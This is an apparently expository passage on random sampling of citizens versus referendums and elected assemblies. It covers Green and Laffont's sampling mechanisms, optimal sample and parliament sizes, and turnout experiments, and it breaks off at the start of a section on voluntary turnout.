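Suppose 52% of a large electorate prefer X to Y. In a random sample of 1,000, the expected number of supporters of X is 520, with a standard deviation of about 16. Y wins if fewer than 500 of the sample support X, which happens about one time in ten. The table gives the risk for other sample sizes. It assumes that nobody refuses to serve, members vote as they would have in a full referendum, and a coin toss breaks ties.

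| Size of sample | Chance of reversing a 52% majority | Chance of reversing a 55% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.08% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | less than one in a trillion |

The calculation does not include the size of the electorate. A sample of 1,000 people is as reliable in a country of 100 million as in a city of 100,000, as long as it is a small part of the whole.

Errors are also most common when the vote is close, which is when they do least harm. A sample of 5,000 reverses a 50.5% majority about one time in four, but the losers then outnumber the winners by only 1% of the electorate.

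A majority vote ignores how much people care, though, and samples do worse when a few people have a great deal at stake. A new airport might be worth $40 to almost everyone in a city of a million but cost 1,000 residents $100,000 each, for a total benefit of about $40 million and a total loss of $100 million. A majority would approve it whether the whole city voted or only a sample. If the members of a sample of 2,000 instead said how much they would gain or lose, and the larger total won, one badly affected resident would be enough to stop the project. Such a sample would contain two of these residents on average, but about one sample in seven would contain none and would approve the airport.

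### More influence for fewer people

Sampling gives each member's vote more influence but lowers the total, so it doesn't get around the ceiling on influence. In the fair-coin case, a member of a sample of 2,000 has an influence of about 1 in 56, compared with 1 in 1,250 for a voter among a million. But the members' influence adds up to only 36, against about 800 for the full electorate. Before the draw, a citizen's average influence under sampling is about 1 in 28,000.

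The gain comes from holding the lottery before anyone has spent time on the question. The 998,000 people who aren't chosen know that their influence is zero and can ignore the question. The other 2,000 know that theirs is 1 in 56, and only they spend time and effort on research and voting. For a member with a valuation of $1,000, research that was certain to reverse a mistaken vote is worth about $18, compared with 80 cents in the full electorate. If the share for X could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the research is worth $5 in the sample and one cent in the full electorate.

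That is a big improvement, but $18 is still a small return for ten hours spent studying a pension reform. How much sampling helps depends on how hard it is for people to inform themselves, and on what they do if they decide not to.

### Green and Laffont's model

In *Imperfect Personal Information and the Demand Revealing Process*, the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1977) apply the Clarke mechanism to a random sample deciding on one public project. Members of the sample state what the project is worth to them after paying their share of its cost, so a statement can be negative. The project goes ahead if the total is at least zero. Anyone whose statement changed the result pays the loss this caused the other members.

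Suppose three members state valuations of +$100, −$60 and −$30 for a project. The total is +$10, so the project goes ahead. Without the first member it would have failed, leaving the other two $90 better off, so the first member pays $90 for a result worth $100. Understating the valuation at $80 would save the $90 but lose the project. The second member could block the project by claiming −$200, but would then owe $70, the net loss to the other two, to avoid a loss of $60. Whatever the others state, no member can gain by misstating their own valuation.

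Members may still have little reason to find out what the project is really worth to them. Consider a member who would value it at $80 but has not thought about it and writes down zero. The mistake changes the outcome only if the other members' statements total between −$80 and zero. If those statements are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100, this happens about 3% of the time with 100 other members, and the average loss when it does is about $40. The expected loss from the careless answer is therefore about $1.30. It falls to 13 cents with 10,000 other members and to about a penny with a million.

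In the model, members do not know their own valuations at first. Each of them regards their valuation as a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation r, and can learn it exactly by paying a personal information cost. Green and Laffont prove that a member who does not pay does best to answer zero, the middle of the range. Suppose j other members have learned their valuations. The member's gain from joining them is then

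r(√(j + 1) − √j)/√(2π) ≈ r/(2√(2πj)).

The first expression is the average value added by one more valuation. Choosing the better option on the basis of j valuations is worth r√j/√(2π) on average to the people who hold them. A new member raises j by one, and Clarke's payments give that member all of the resulting increase in value.

Members inform themselves if their own cost of doing so is below some cut-off c\*, at which the gain equals the cost. There can be only one such cut-off, because a higher one would mean more informed members and so a smaller gain for each, while the cost at the cut-off would be larger. The cut-off must also fall to zero as the sample grows. If it stayed above, say, $1, the number of informed members would grow without limit, and the gain would eventually drop below $1.

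The next table works this out for r = $100 and costs spread evenly between $0 and $100.

| Size of sample | Cut-off c\* | Members who learn their valuation | What they spend in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7 | 7 | $26 |
| 10,000 | $1.58 | 158 | $125 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.34 | 3,400 | $580 |

In a larger sample, a smaller proportion of members work out their real valuations, but the number who do still rises. The organiser therefore has to balance a higher proportion of careless answers and more money spent on information against the lower sampling error that comes from counting more real valuations.

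Green and Laffont look for the sample size that minimizes the sum of these losses. They model the share of people whose cost is at most c as F(c) = cᵐ/K, with m between 0 and 1. The smaller m is, the more people have costs close to zero. They state that the best sample size grows as N^((2+m)/(2+2m−m²)), where N is the population.

That rate does not follow from their own formulas. The loss from sampling error is proportional to N/j. Average spending per informed member is proportional to the cut-off, and so to 1/√j, which makes total spending proportional to √j. The sum of the loss and the spending is smallest when j grows as N^(2/3), whatever m is. Since j grows as n^(2/(2+m)) in a sample of n, the best sample size grows as N^((2+m)/3). This agrees with the printed rate at m = 1, but the correct exponent is 0.83 rather than 0.91 at m = ½, and 0.70 rather than 0.96 at m = 1/10. The correction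 strengthens Green and Laffont's case, because it makes the best sample a smaller part of a large population.

But the model is a weak argument for small samples at realistic sizes. With m = 1, the best sample is a fixed share of the population, roughly 20K/ρ, where K is now the highest information cost anyone faces and ρ is the organiser's uncertainty about the population's average valuation. If ρ is $10, this share is above 100% unless everyone can learn their valuation for less than 50 cents. In the table's example, the organiser should therefore ask everybody. This does no harm, because members who do not learn their valuation write down zero, which costs nothing and leaves the total unchanged, and a few of the extra people asked turn out to have low information costs.

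### When careless answers count

A real ballot offers no such harmless answer. Someone who has not studied the question but must choose between X and Y will usually pick one on a hunch, and a hunch is counted the same as a considered judgement. Green and Laffont say that in this case the number of informed members could well fall once the sample passes a certain size. The best sample size would then stay about the same however large the population becomes. They base this on their own earlier paper, in which members could acquire as much accuracy as they liked, a model they could solve only by simulation.

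A simplified version shows how this can happen. Costs are still spread evenly between $0 and $100, but members who skip the work write down a random figure with the same spread as the real valuations. Replacing a random figure with the true one is then worth r/√(2πn), because every member's figure, informed or not, adds random variation to the total. In a sample of 100 the cut-off is about $4 and four members inform themselves. In a sample of 10,000 it is 40 cents and 40 members do, and in a sample of a million it is 4 cents and 400 do. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the number of informed members and the random variation in the total both grow tenfold, so a million people decide no better than a hundred.

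If it costs every member at least $1 to learn their valuation, a sample of more than about 1,600 members produces only noise. In a sample that large, each member gains less than $1 from giving an accurate answer, so nobody does the work.

This is a much better argument for a small deciding body than the version with harmless zeros. But it depends on people's hunches being unrelated to what they would want if they thought about the question, which is too pessimistic when they can follow a party or a trusted newspaper. The more reliable these shortcuts are, the less there is to gain from a smaller group.

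### How many people to draw

The other good reason to keep the sample small is that serving may burden every member, whether or not they learn much, as jury duty takes up a juror's day. Suppose each member bears the same cost c and ends up knowing their valuation.

Let the population's average valuation be unknown, with a bell curve of standard deviation ρ around zero. An organiser who knew the average could always choose the better option, which would be worth ρ/√(2π) per person. The average in a sample of n misses the true one by about σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual valuations. Basing the decision on the sample therefore loses

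Nσ²/(2√(2π)ρn)

across the whole population, as long as n is large enough for the error to be small compared with ρ. (A larger ρ reduces the loss because it makes it less likely that the true average lies so close to zero that a sampling error changes the decision.) The members' costs come to cn. The sum of the two is smallest at

n\* = σ√(N/(2√(2π)ρc)).

In a population of a million people, with a spread of $100, an uncertainty of $10 and a cost of $50 per member, the best sample has about 2,000 members. They bear $100,000 in costs, and sampling error costs the population about another $100,000. A perfect decision would be worth $4 million, so the sample secures about $3.8 million after costs. If everyone did the same work, it would cost $50 million, far more than the decision is worth.

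Getting the size exactly right is not very important. With half or twice as many members, the combined loss is $250,000 instead of $200,000, a difference of five cents per inhabitant. The cost per member makes more difference. If each member gives up several weekends, worth $2,000, the best sample has only about 240 people. (The formula gives 316, but the approximation behind it runs high for small samples.)

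For a population of 100 million and a cost of $50, n\* is about 20,000. Because n\* grows with the square root of N, a hundredfold increase in population increases the sample only tenfold. How fast n\* grows with N depends on how quickly costs rise with sample size.

| What the organiser counts as a cost | How the total cost grows | How the best number grows |
|---|---|---|
| The same information cost for every member | as n | as N^(1/2) |
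| Subsidies that grow with everyone else's statements | as n² | as N^(1/3) |
| Information costs when only low-cost members do the work | as the square root of the number informed | as N^(2/3), for the number informed |

The second row comes from Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*. They use a related mechanism, devised by Theodore Groves, that rewards honesty with subsidies. If the project goes ahead, each member receives the sum of what all the others said it was worth to them. The total subsidy grows with the square of the sample size, and Green and Laffont treat all of it as waste. They prove that the best sample grows no faster than the cube root of the population, and their simulations suggest it grows at about that rate. When the spread of valuations is ten times the planner's uncertainty, as in the example above, they find that the best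 sample is 238 for a million people and 1,300 for 100 million.

They call this way of counting pessimistic, and it is, because a subsidy moves money from one person to another and destroys little of it. They also find that if the planner already has a strong view about which option is better, a sample is worth its cost only in large populations.

The Clarke mechanism avoids most of the expense. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*, show that when valuations are centred on zero, the total that members pay grows only with the square root of their number. For 2,000 members and a spread of $100, the total is about $900. The organisers cannot share this money among the members, because members would then have a reason to misstate their valuations to raise the refund. Gary-Bobo and Jaaidane (2000), in *Polling mechanisms and the demand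 revelation problem*, instead give the surplus to the people outside the sample, whose behaviour does not affect it. In the example, each of them would receive less than a tenth of a cent.

Auriol and Gary-Bobo (2001), in *On Robust Constitution Design*, build the same idea into a theory of constitutions. They cite Green and Laffont's *Incentives in Public Decision-Making* (1979) for the point that honest reporting and a balanced budget may be incompatible if every citizen reports a valuation. In their own model, there is always someone outside the sample to absorb any budget imbalance.

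Each representative in this model is drawn at random and bears a fixed cost. The people who write the constitution do not know what future citizens will want, and they do not trust the official who will carry out decisions. If the rules let that official add a prior estimate of public opinion to the representatives' reports, the official could choose an estimate that produced the result he or she wanted. Auriol and Gary-Bobo show that a rule that adds up the representatives' reports and gives prior estimates no weight prevents this manipulation, and is still the best available when prior knowledge is very vague.

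Their worked example has three options, and by its formulas the best sample size again grows with the square root of the population. With the numbers used above, that size is a little under 3,000. They do not think a constitution should fix the figure, because it depends on how much people's valuations differ.

Auriol and Gary-Bobo's later paper, *On the optimal number of representatives* (2012), compares the square-root formula with the number of representatives in 100 countries and reports a good fit. By that formula, the United States has too few representatives, and France and Italy have too many. These representatives are elected, so the fit is little evidence about lotteries, and it could also have arisen for reasons unrelated to sampling error. Auriol and Gary-Bobo say that they use random selection as a stand-in for an ideal election and are not defending it as a practical system.

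### Why members have to be paid or bound to serve

The calculation of n\* assumes that all 2,000 members spend $50 on learning what they want, but they would not do so if left to themselves. By Green and Laffont's formula, each member of that sample gains about 45 cents from reporting their valuation accurately instead of reporting zero. Even that estimate is high, because the formula treats other people's valuations as independent draws around zero. If members are as unsure as the organiser about the population's average, with an uncertainty of $10, the total is much less likely to be close to zero, and the gain falls to about 10 cents.

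One more accurate answer in a sample of 2,000 is worth about $50 to the population, which is why 2,000 is the best sample size. The member who gives that answer receives only a five-hundredth of that value, because the sample is a five-hundredth of the population. Under Clarke's scheme, members pay for the effect of their statements on the rest of the sample, but not for the effect on the 998,000 people outside it.

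No sample size closes this gap. Even a citizen who decided the question alone would gain only about $40 from learning his or her own valuation, and so would not spend $50 on it. The organisers therefore have to pay members or oblige them to serve. Paying 2,000 members $50 each is affordable, at 10 cents per inhabitant.

Paying members gets them to attend, but Green and Laffont doubt that it can make them think. They divide the work of becoming informed into gathering facts and working out what those facts mean for one's own life. The organisers can pay for the fact-gathering or do it themselves, and doing it once for everybody is cheaper than leaving each member to do it alone. But members have to do the second part themselves, and nobody can tell a member who has done it from one who collects the $50 and writes down a hunch.

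Green and Laffont raise a further problem. Whenever members can choose whether to work out how a proposal would affect them, the total reflects only those who find it easy. Suppose half the sample can see at a glance that a tax reform would save them $50. The other half would lose $80, but their finances are complicated and they would need an accountant to discover this, so they write down zero. The reform passes, although it costs the average person $15.

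The organisers could try to correct for this by paying a smaller group to investigate fully and using the results to adjust the total. But its members would know that their answers affected the adjustment as well as the total, so telling the truth would not always be their best choice. Green and Laffont see no easy remedy. The problem is smaller if everyone in the sample investigates fully, which is another reason to prefer a small group that the organisers can support properly.

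Sampling does help against collusion, to which the Clarke mechanism is very vulnerable. If two members each claim that a project is worth a million dollars to them, it goes ahead even without one of the claims, so neither changes the result and neither pays. Green and Laffont point out that such partners would have trouble finding each other in a random sample. The chance that a lottery for 2,000 places in a population of a million picks two particular friends is about 4 in a million. Green and Laffont (1979) conclude that no mechanism can be proof against every possible coalition, although a known coalition can be treated as one person. Sampling also gives less protection once the members have met, and a citizens' assembly that spends several weekends together gives them plenty of time to collude.

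### Decisions that are not a choice between two options

Many public decisions involve a budget, a plan with dozens of parts or a list of people. For these decisions, how large the sample must be depends on what the organisers mean by representing the population.

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) represents people and options as points in space, where a person is worse off the further the chosen option is from them. It measures a panel's choice by the ratio of the total distance it produces to the lowest possible total, and derives bounds on the panel size that keeps this ratio low. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) also studies how many people a plain lottery must draw, and emphasizes that the number depends on the range of possible outcomes and the structure of people's preferences. Citizens' assemblies usually set quotas for groups such as age bands, but it is hard to say which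 quotas make sense before knowing the panel's size.

The sharpest results so far concern committee elections. In *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, Kehne (2026) considers an organiser who must choose a committee of k members after seeing only a random sample of the ballots, on which voters approve as many candidates as they like. The committee must not leave out any group large and united enough to deserve a seat. This means that if at least 1/k of the population (a tenth, for a committee of ten) approve of the same candidate, at least one of those people must approve of someone on the committee.

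Sample-based versions of the standard voting rules need a number of ballots that grows roughly as k⁵, where k is the number of seats. Kehne constructs a rule for which the number grows roughly as k⁴, and proves that some elections require at least about k³ under any rule. For ten seats, these powers are 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000. They show how fast the requirement grows and should not be taken as actual sample sizes, since the full formula for the new rule includes the ninth power of log k. The required sample depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, and does not depend on the size of the population.

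The sample has to be so large because the organiser must measure the size of groups precisely. There is always a committee of k members that leaves out no group larger than 1/(k + 1) of the population. For ten seats that is 9.1%, which gives the organiser a margin of less than one percentage point below the 10% that the condition allows. If the condition is tightened to 9.1%, the margin disappears, and Kehne shows that no number of sampled ballots is enough to satisfy it reliably in every election. Slightly looser conditions need far fewer ballots, as did the real votes on local budgets that Kehne examined.

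These results all assume that members' preferences are what matters. If a question has a right answer and some people are better at finding it, a lottery can throw away useful knowledge. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) considers a vote weighted by each person's ability to judge correctly. If people judge independently, leaving out anyone with a positive weight makes a correct decision less likely. In practice nobody knows the right weights, and the paper describes a case in which a lottery could do better than an unweighted vote of everyone. When poor judges far outnumber good ones, a small group drawn at random may by luck contain an unusually high share of the good ones, though it could just as easily miss them.

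A sample can inform the vote without deciding the outcome. Britz and Gersbach propose that a sample group first reveal what it knows, and that all citizens then vote. Members of the group receive a tax privilege that depends on the outcome, which gives them a reason to be truthful. In their model, the whole electorate could not achieve the same result just by talking among themselves before the vote. This arrangement lets everyone keep a ballot and requires information from only a few people, but everybody still has to turn out, each with the same tiny chance of changing the result.

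## The view that elected representatives should decide

Almost every large democracy already leaves most of its decisions to a few hundred people, chosen by election rather than by lottery. Defenders point out that a member of parliament can study a pension reform full time, at public expense, so that other citizens don't have to. Each member also has a substantial chance of deciding the outcome, about 1 in 12.5 in a 100-seat assembly if the other members vote as if by coin toss. Research that was certain to reverse a mistaken vote would therefore be worth $80 to a member who values the right outcome at $1,000, compared with 80 cents to a voter with the same valuation in a referendum of a million people.

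A random sample of citizens offers much the same advantages as an elected body, but its members never have to answer for what they decided. Elected members usually want to keep their seats, so they have a reason to consider how voters will judge their decisions. James Madison, defending the proposed US constitution in 1788, expected frequent elections to remind members of the House that they depended on the people.

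*Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) describes three problems that could arise without representatives. If all citizens studied every issue, they would have time for little else and would mostly duplicate each other's work. If they voted without studying, the results would be erratic or easy to sway with simplistic publicity. If only a few people voted, some groups would probably be under-represented.

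### A citizen's influence in two stages

Citizens still have to elect the members, though, and each citizen is again one voter among many. Suppose N voters live in k districts of equal size. Each district elects one representative, who votes in the assembly for whichever option most of the district prefers. If everybody tosses a fair coin, a citizen's choice between X and Y changes the result only when the rest of the district is tied and the other representatives are tied too. The earlier formula for a tie, applied to a district of N/k voters and then to an assembly of k members, gives

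√(2k/(πN)) × √(2/(πk)) = 2/(π√N).

The number of districts cancels out. With a million voters in 100 districts, the chance of a tie is 1 in 125 in the district and 1 in 12.5 in the assembly. With 400 districts, the chances are 1 in 63 and 1 in 25. Either way the citizen's influence is about 1 in 1,570, which is 20% less than in a referendum. (With only a handful of districts the loss is a little smaller.)

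Letting district representatives decide inevitably reduces voters' total influence, because no rule gives voters more of it than a simple majority vote. The loss comes from cases where one option narrowly wins most of the districts but loses heavily in the rest, and so wins with fewer votes. If every voter chooses by coin toss and there are many districts, the option with fewer votes wins about one time in five.

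The loss disappears if X is equally popular everywhere but nobody knows how popular. Suppose its support could be anything from 45% to 55%. The chance of a tie in a district of 10,000 voters is then about 1 in 1,000. A tied district suggests that the whole country is closely divided, in which case every split of the other seats is about equally likely. The chance of an even split in an assembly of 100 is therefore about 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000, the same as in a referendum of a million people.

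In practice, districts differ, so a voter in a marginal seat has far more influence than one in a safe seat, just as voters' influence varied among American states in 2008. But dividing the country into districts does not increase the average voter's influence. Elections solve the incentive problem for the 100 people in the assembly, but not for the million who choose them.

### An experiment on turnout in two stages

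These calculations assume that people can work out how much influence they have, which is harder with two stages than with one. Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024) tested this with 168 students at Osaka University in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, which they believe reports the first experiment on turnout in two-stage voting.

Each election had two candidates and three groups of voters. Participants formed one group of 7 or 21 members, and computers filled the other two and voted as the theory predicts. A participant earned 1,000 points if their candidate won. Before each election, participants stated the highest cost they would accept to vote, from 0 to 200 points, and the computer then drew their actual cost at random. Under the winner-take-all rule, the candidate with more votes in a group received the group's whole weight, which was proportional to its population. Under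 the proportional rule, the candidates split that weight in proportion to their votes. Every participant faced 18 combinations of group size and support under both rules.

Group size affected turnout much less than the theory predicted. When support is evenly divided, people in three groups of 7 have more influence than people in three groups of 21, and the theory predicts turnout under winner-take-all of 52% in the small groups and 36% in the large ones. Actual turnout was 48% and 46%. In a regression across all the combinations, the effect of the larger group was about five percentage points under winner-take-all and close to zero under the proportional rule.

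Participants also seem to have misjudged the second stage. Under winner-take-all, a group of 7 has as much say as each of two groups of 21, because any two of the three groups can outvote the third. The smaller group's members should therefore vote as often as people in three equal groups of 7, but only 41% of them did.

The largest errors came from people who knew their candidate was behind in their own group. In theory, supporters of the less popular option should vote at a higher rate. The table shows the results for three groups of 21. Each participant had a 35% chance of supporting one candidate and a 65% chance of supporting the other, and the computer groups were evenly divided.

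| Rule | Candidate's position in the group | Predicted turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Behind | 37% | 18% |
| Winner-take-all | Ahead | 30% | 44% |
| Proportional | Behind | 44% | 22% |
| Proportional | Ahead | 33% | 52% |

Of the 13 combinations in which one candidate was ahead, turnout among the trailing candidate's supporters was significantly lower than predicted in 10 under winner-take-all and in 11 under the proportional rule. Where one candidate led both in the group and overall, the minority's expected payoff was 23% below the theoretical level under winner-take-all and 38% below it under the proportional rule.

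Hizen and colleagues did not include a direct vote for comparison, so their experiment cannot show whether districts raise or lower turnout. The predicted chance of casting the deciding vote was also about 7% in three evenly divided groups of 21, far higher than in a national election. If people behave similarly in real districts, though, supporters of the weaker party in a safe seat will stay at home even more often than their small influence would justify.

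### One election for many decisions

Representation saves a great deal of time. Suppose an assembly takes 200 decisions in four years, each worth $1,000 to a voter who always agrees with the same one of two candidates. With a million voters who choose as if by coin toss, voting in 200 separate referendums would be worth $80 to this person but would cost $2,000 at $10 a trip to the polls. Voting for a representative would be worth about $64 and cost $10.

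Under less generous assumptions, voting in the election is no longer worth the trip. If support could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, voting is worth $1, which is still 200 times as much as voting in one referendum. But few voters agree with a candidate about everything. Someone who sides with one candidate on 120 questions and with the other on 80 has only a fifth as much at stake as someone who agrees with one candidate on all 200.

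Combining many questions in one vote can also make decisions worse. Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018), in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, give an example with two issues, say taxes and defence, that each have a right answer. Half the population is right about taxes two-thirds of the time and about defence one-third of the time, and for the other half the rates are reversed. However the voters choose their representatives, the assembly's average member will be right no more than half the time on at least one of the issues. Electing a separate body for each issue would avoid this, but voters would have twice as many candidates to assess.

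A second argument is that judging a person may be easier than judging a policy. Someone may know how much growth they would give up for more equality but not what a particular tax reform would do. A representative who shares their values and understands the tax code can cast a better vote for them than they could. In Green-Armytage's model, voters can be wrong about the issue or about what the representative wants, and the option to delegate can only make their votes more accurate, because they use it only when it helps.

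This conclusion depends on people knowing how well they understand both the issue and the representative. The model takes that knowledge as given, but Downs's argument suggests that people will not put much effort into acquiring it. In the example above, research that was certain to correct a mistaken choice of candidate is worth about $127 if everyone else tosses a coin. If support could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, the same research is worth only $2, which is too little to justify an evening of reading about the candidates.

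Voters need less information if they rely on party labels. A voter who knows only a candidate's party can still predict most of that candidate's votes in the legislature, and Downs thought that parties' ideologies save voters the trouble of comparing policies. But a label is not much help to voters who would stay with their party whatever it did. Godefroy and Klein's *Parliament Shapes and Sizes* cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels for the view that party loyalty is the main influence on how people vote.

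### How many representatives there should be

Published answers range from a few hundred members to a large part of the population. The best known is the cube-root rule, which the political scientist Rein Taagepera proposed in 1972. He assumed that members divide their time equally between constituents and colleagues. If M people are politically active and the assembly has A seats, each member has M/A constituents to talk to, while the members form about A²/2 pairs among themselves. Setting the two equal gives

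A = (2M)^(1/3),

or 200 seats for 4 million active people.

Margaritondo, in *Size of National Assemblies*, points out that this reasoning compares one member's constituents with the whole assembly's conversations. One member's share of those conversations is about A/2, so the same reasoning gives A = √(2M), or about 2,800 seats. One could still derive the cube root by assuming that each member has to follow what every pair of colleagues says to each other, but an assembly of 200 has 19,900 pairs. He also sees no evidence for the assumed equal division of time.

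The sizes of actual parliaments do not settle how large a parliament should be. A cube-root rule would mean an exponent of 0.33. Margaritondo finds that 0.45 fits Taagepera's data best, and reports that Auriol and Gary-Bobo found about 0.4 for 100 countries. Revel, Lin and Halpern get 0.36 from 240 legislatures, counting both chambers, in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (2021). Existing parliaments also may not be the right size, and many of the countries in Taagepera's data were corrupt or authoritarian.

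Margaritondo thinks no formula of this kind is precise enough to guide policy, because an error of 0.03 in the exponent changes the recommended size by about 40% even in a country of 617,000 people. He overstates the problem, since a fitted line with a higher exponent also has a lower starting value, and the two errors partly cancel. But he is right to be wary of how people use such formulas. The media presented the cube-root rule as scientific support for one side in Italy's 2020 referendum, in which voters approved cutting parliament from 945 members to 600.

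Auriol and Gary-Bobo derive their square-root rule from the same trade-off that determines the best size of a random sample. They report that countries with more representatives than the rule recommends tend to have more red tape and higher barriers to entrepreneurship. This is only a correlation, and a government that favors large institutions might well produce both. In a 1998 version of the paper, they assume that people must make an effort to discover their own preferences. If this effort is valuable enough to society, everyone should take part, and representatives are justified only when the effort is too burdensome.

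In Godefroy and Klein's model, the best size of parliament also grows with the square root of the population on issues that do not divide people by party. Policy is a point on a line, each person's loss is the square of their distance from it, and parliament adopts the average of what its members want. The size that best balances sampling error against the cost of members is n = σ√(N/c), where N is the population, σ is the spread in what people want and c is the cost per member.

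These models measure how well an assembly reflects what people want. If a question has a right answer, a few good judges may do better than an accurate cross-section of the public. Magdon-Ismail and Xia imagine voters whose chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99%. The average is just below one half, so a referendum with enough voters almost certainly gives the wrong answer. If instead every group of five sends its best judge, the average representative is right more than 80% of the time, and a large assembly of them is almost certain to be right.

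Larger groups would send even better judges, but fewer of them. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that if extra representatives cost nothing, the best group size never exceeds a fixed number, however large the population becomes. The best assembly therefore grows in proportion to the population. For the US House of Representatives, they suppose that each of 235 million voters is right between 45% and 52% of the time and that each district elects its best judge. The present House of 435 would then be about 20% less accurate than the best possible assembly. Doubling its size would raise its accuracy to 88%, and making it five times larger would bring it close to the optimum.

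Revel and colleagues show that the assembly could not be much smaller even if voters could pick the best judges in the whole country. In their model, the assembly consists of the k most competent people in a population of n. If competence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best k is between 17% and 50% of n.

The share of the population that belongs in the assembly does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose a body's members are each right 90% of the time, and two less competent people join. The newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one if the body was going to be wrong by one vote and both of them are right. They do the reverse if it was going to be right by one vote and both are wrong. The body is nine times as likely to be right by one vote as wrong by one vote, so the newcomers help if they are more than nine times as likely to both be right as to both be wrong. This is true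 whenever each of them is right more than 75% of the time. The assembly's share holds up because people that competent are no smaller a share of a large population than of a small one.

In a country of 100 million this would mean a parliament of at least 17 million. The number is so high because the model puts no price on members and counts every gain in accuracy, however tiny. Once members cost money, Magdon-Ismail and Xia find that the best number grows only with the logarithm of the population. For example, suppose a right decision is worth $100 to each inhabitant, each member costs $50,000, and members are right 60% of the time. The best assembly then has about 100 members for a million people and about 300 for 100 million. If larger groups send representatives who are close to perfect, the number need not grow at all. (The introduction to their paper swaps these last two cases, but the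 theorem and its proof have them the right way round.)

| Model | What limits the size of the assembly | Effect of a population 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Time spent talking to colleagues | 4.6 times as many members |
| Auriol and Gary-Bobo | The cost of each member, against sampling error | 10 times as many |
| Magdon-Ismail and Xia, with costs | The cost of each member, against the risk of a wrong answer | About 200 more in the example |
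| Revel and colleagues | The falling competence of extra members | 100 times as many |

Much of the difference between the models comes from what they assume an extra member adds. If members represent preferences, the loss from sampling error falls only in inverse proportion to their number, so a larger country has good reason to pay for many more of them. A few hundred are enough if members are instead independent judges who are right more often than not, because the risk of a wrong decision then falls exponentially as members are added. Models that leave out the cost of members push the recommended number towards a fixed share of the population.

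Revel and colleagues also ask when a small assembly beats a referendum. If the average voter is right less than half the time, the assembly does so easily. If the average voter is right clearly more than half the time, both are almost certain to be right in a large country. The comparison is difficult only in a narrow range between these two cases. Their formulas imply that with a million voters whose competence varies widely, the single most competent person does better than the whole electorate only if the average voter is right less than roughly 50.2% of the time.

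These results assume that people make their mistakes independently. A million voters who have all read the same misleading headline can be wrong together, and so can 100 representatives. The models also assume that voters elect the most competent people. This is believable for Magdon-Ismail and Xia's groups of five, which they compare to households, but much less so for a district of half a million voters who have little reason to study the candidates.

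### Elected members compared with a random sample

Auriol and Gary-Bobo use a random draw of representatives to stand in for an ideal election, but they concede that most real systems are probably biased. Adding members does not remove this bias. Suppose 52% of the population supports X, but the sort of person who wins elections has only a 47% chance of supporting it. An assembly of 100 such people rejects X about 73% of the time, and an assembly of 1,000 rejects it about 97% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 people from the population rejects it about 10% of the time.

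On questions that divide people by party, however, elections can represent the public better than a lottery. If 52% of people support one party and turnout is equal, proportional representation gives that party 52 of 100 seats. A random sample of 100 people would put that party in the minority about one time in three. Systems without proportional representation match seats to votes less closely. Godefroy and Klein estimate that the largest party in these systems gets, on average, a bonus of around 10% of the seats in the lower chamber, with the rest shared out in proportion to votes.

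Elected members also depend on parties for their nomination and on donors for their campaigns, whereas people chosen by lot have no campaign to pay for. Green-Armytage grants that campaigning can lead politicians to cater to narrow interests. The small influence of each voter makes this worse. If a regulation would earn one company $10 million and cost each of a million residents $15, the company has a strong reason to study it and to support friendly candidates. The residents would lose $15 million in total, but each has too little at stake to look into it.

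Elections give able people a better chance of serving than a lottery does, since a lottery gives everyone the same chance. Green-Armytage hopes this advantage outweighs the flaws of campaigning, but he offers no evidence that it does. The models of competent assemblies show that the gain could be large if voters can recognize ability.

Accountability is probably the better argument for elections, because it requires voters to know less. They need only notice that their pension has shrunk and vote against the people responsible, even if they don't know which pension reform is best. Rival candidates and journalists have their own reasons for examining a member's record, and they can easily tell everyone else about it.

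A member cannot know in advance which votes will be examined. Suppose one vote in fifty is, and a bad one lowers the member's chance of re-election by five percentage points. If the seat is worth $400,000, each careless vote costs the member $400 on average. This is five times the $80 that research was worth to a member who cared only about the outcome, and it applies even if the member has no personal stake in the question.

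The threat of losing the next election is weak for members in safe seats and has no effect on those who plan to retire. Members may also neglect problems that will appear only after the election, or choose a popular mistake over an unpopular decision that would turn out well. Accountability gives them a reason to care what voters will think of their decisions, but this helps only as far as voters can tell good results from bad ones.

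Green-Armytage would make it easier to remove a representative. Under his system of proxy voting, citizens could vote directly on any issue or give their vote to a person of their choice, and take it back at any time. Nobody would be stuck with a representative they had voted against. But a citizen choosing a proxy still controls only one vote in a million, and has no more reason to choose carefully than a referendum voter has to study the question.

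## The view that those who choose to vote decide well enough

A large electorate needs neither a lottery nor an assembly if the people who choose to vote already pick the right option, and there is a good argument that they do. People who care a lot about a question have more reason to vote than people who hardly care, so voluntary turnout gives strong preferences extra weight without anyone having to state or pay for them.

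Ledyard (1984), in *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections*, made this argument precise. In his model the candidates also choose their platforms, and both end up offering the platform with the largest total valuation. Who wins then makes no difference, so nobody votes. Roger Myerson later reworked the analysis for an electorate whose exact size is unknown. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, applied it to a choice between two fixed options, where voters' preferences can have any strength.

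### How turnout can measure how much people care

Suppose a city of a million people votes on a new motorway. It would be worth $100 to each of 900,000 residents, but the other 100,000 live along the route and would each lose $2,000. The total gain is $90 million and the total loss is $200 million, so the city is better off without it. If everyone votes, the motorway wins by nine to one.

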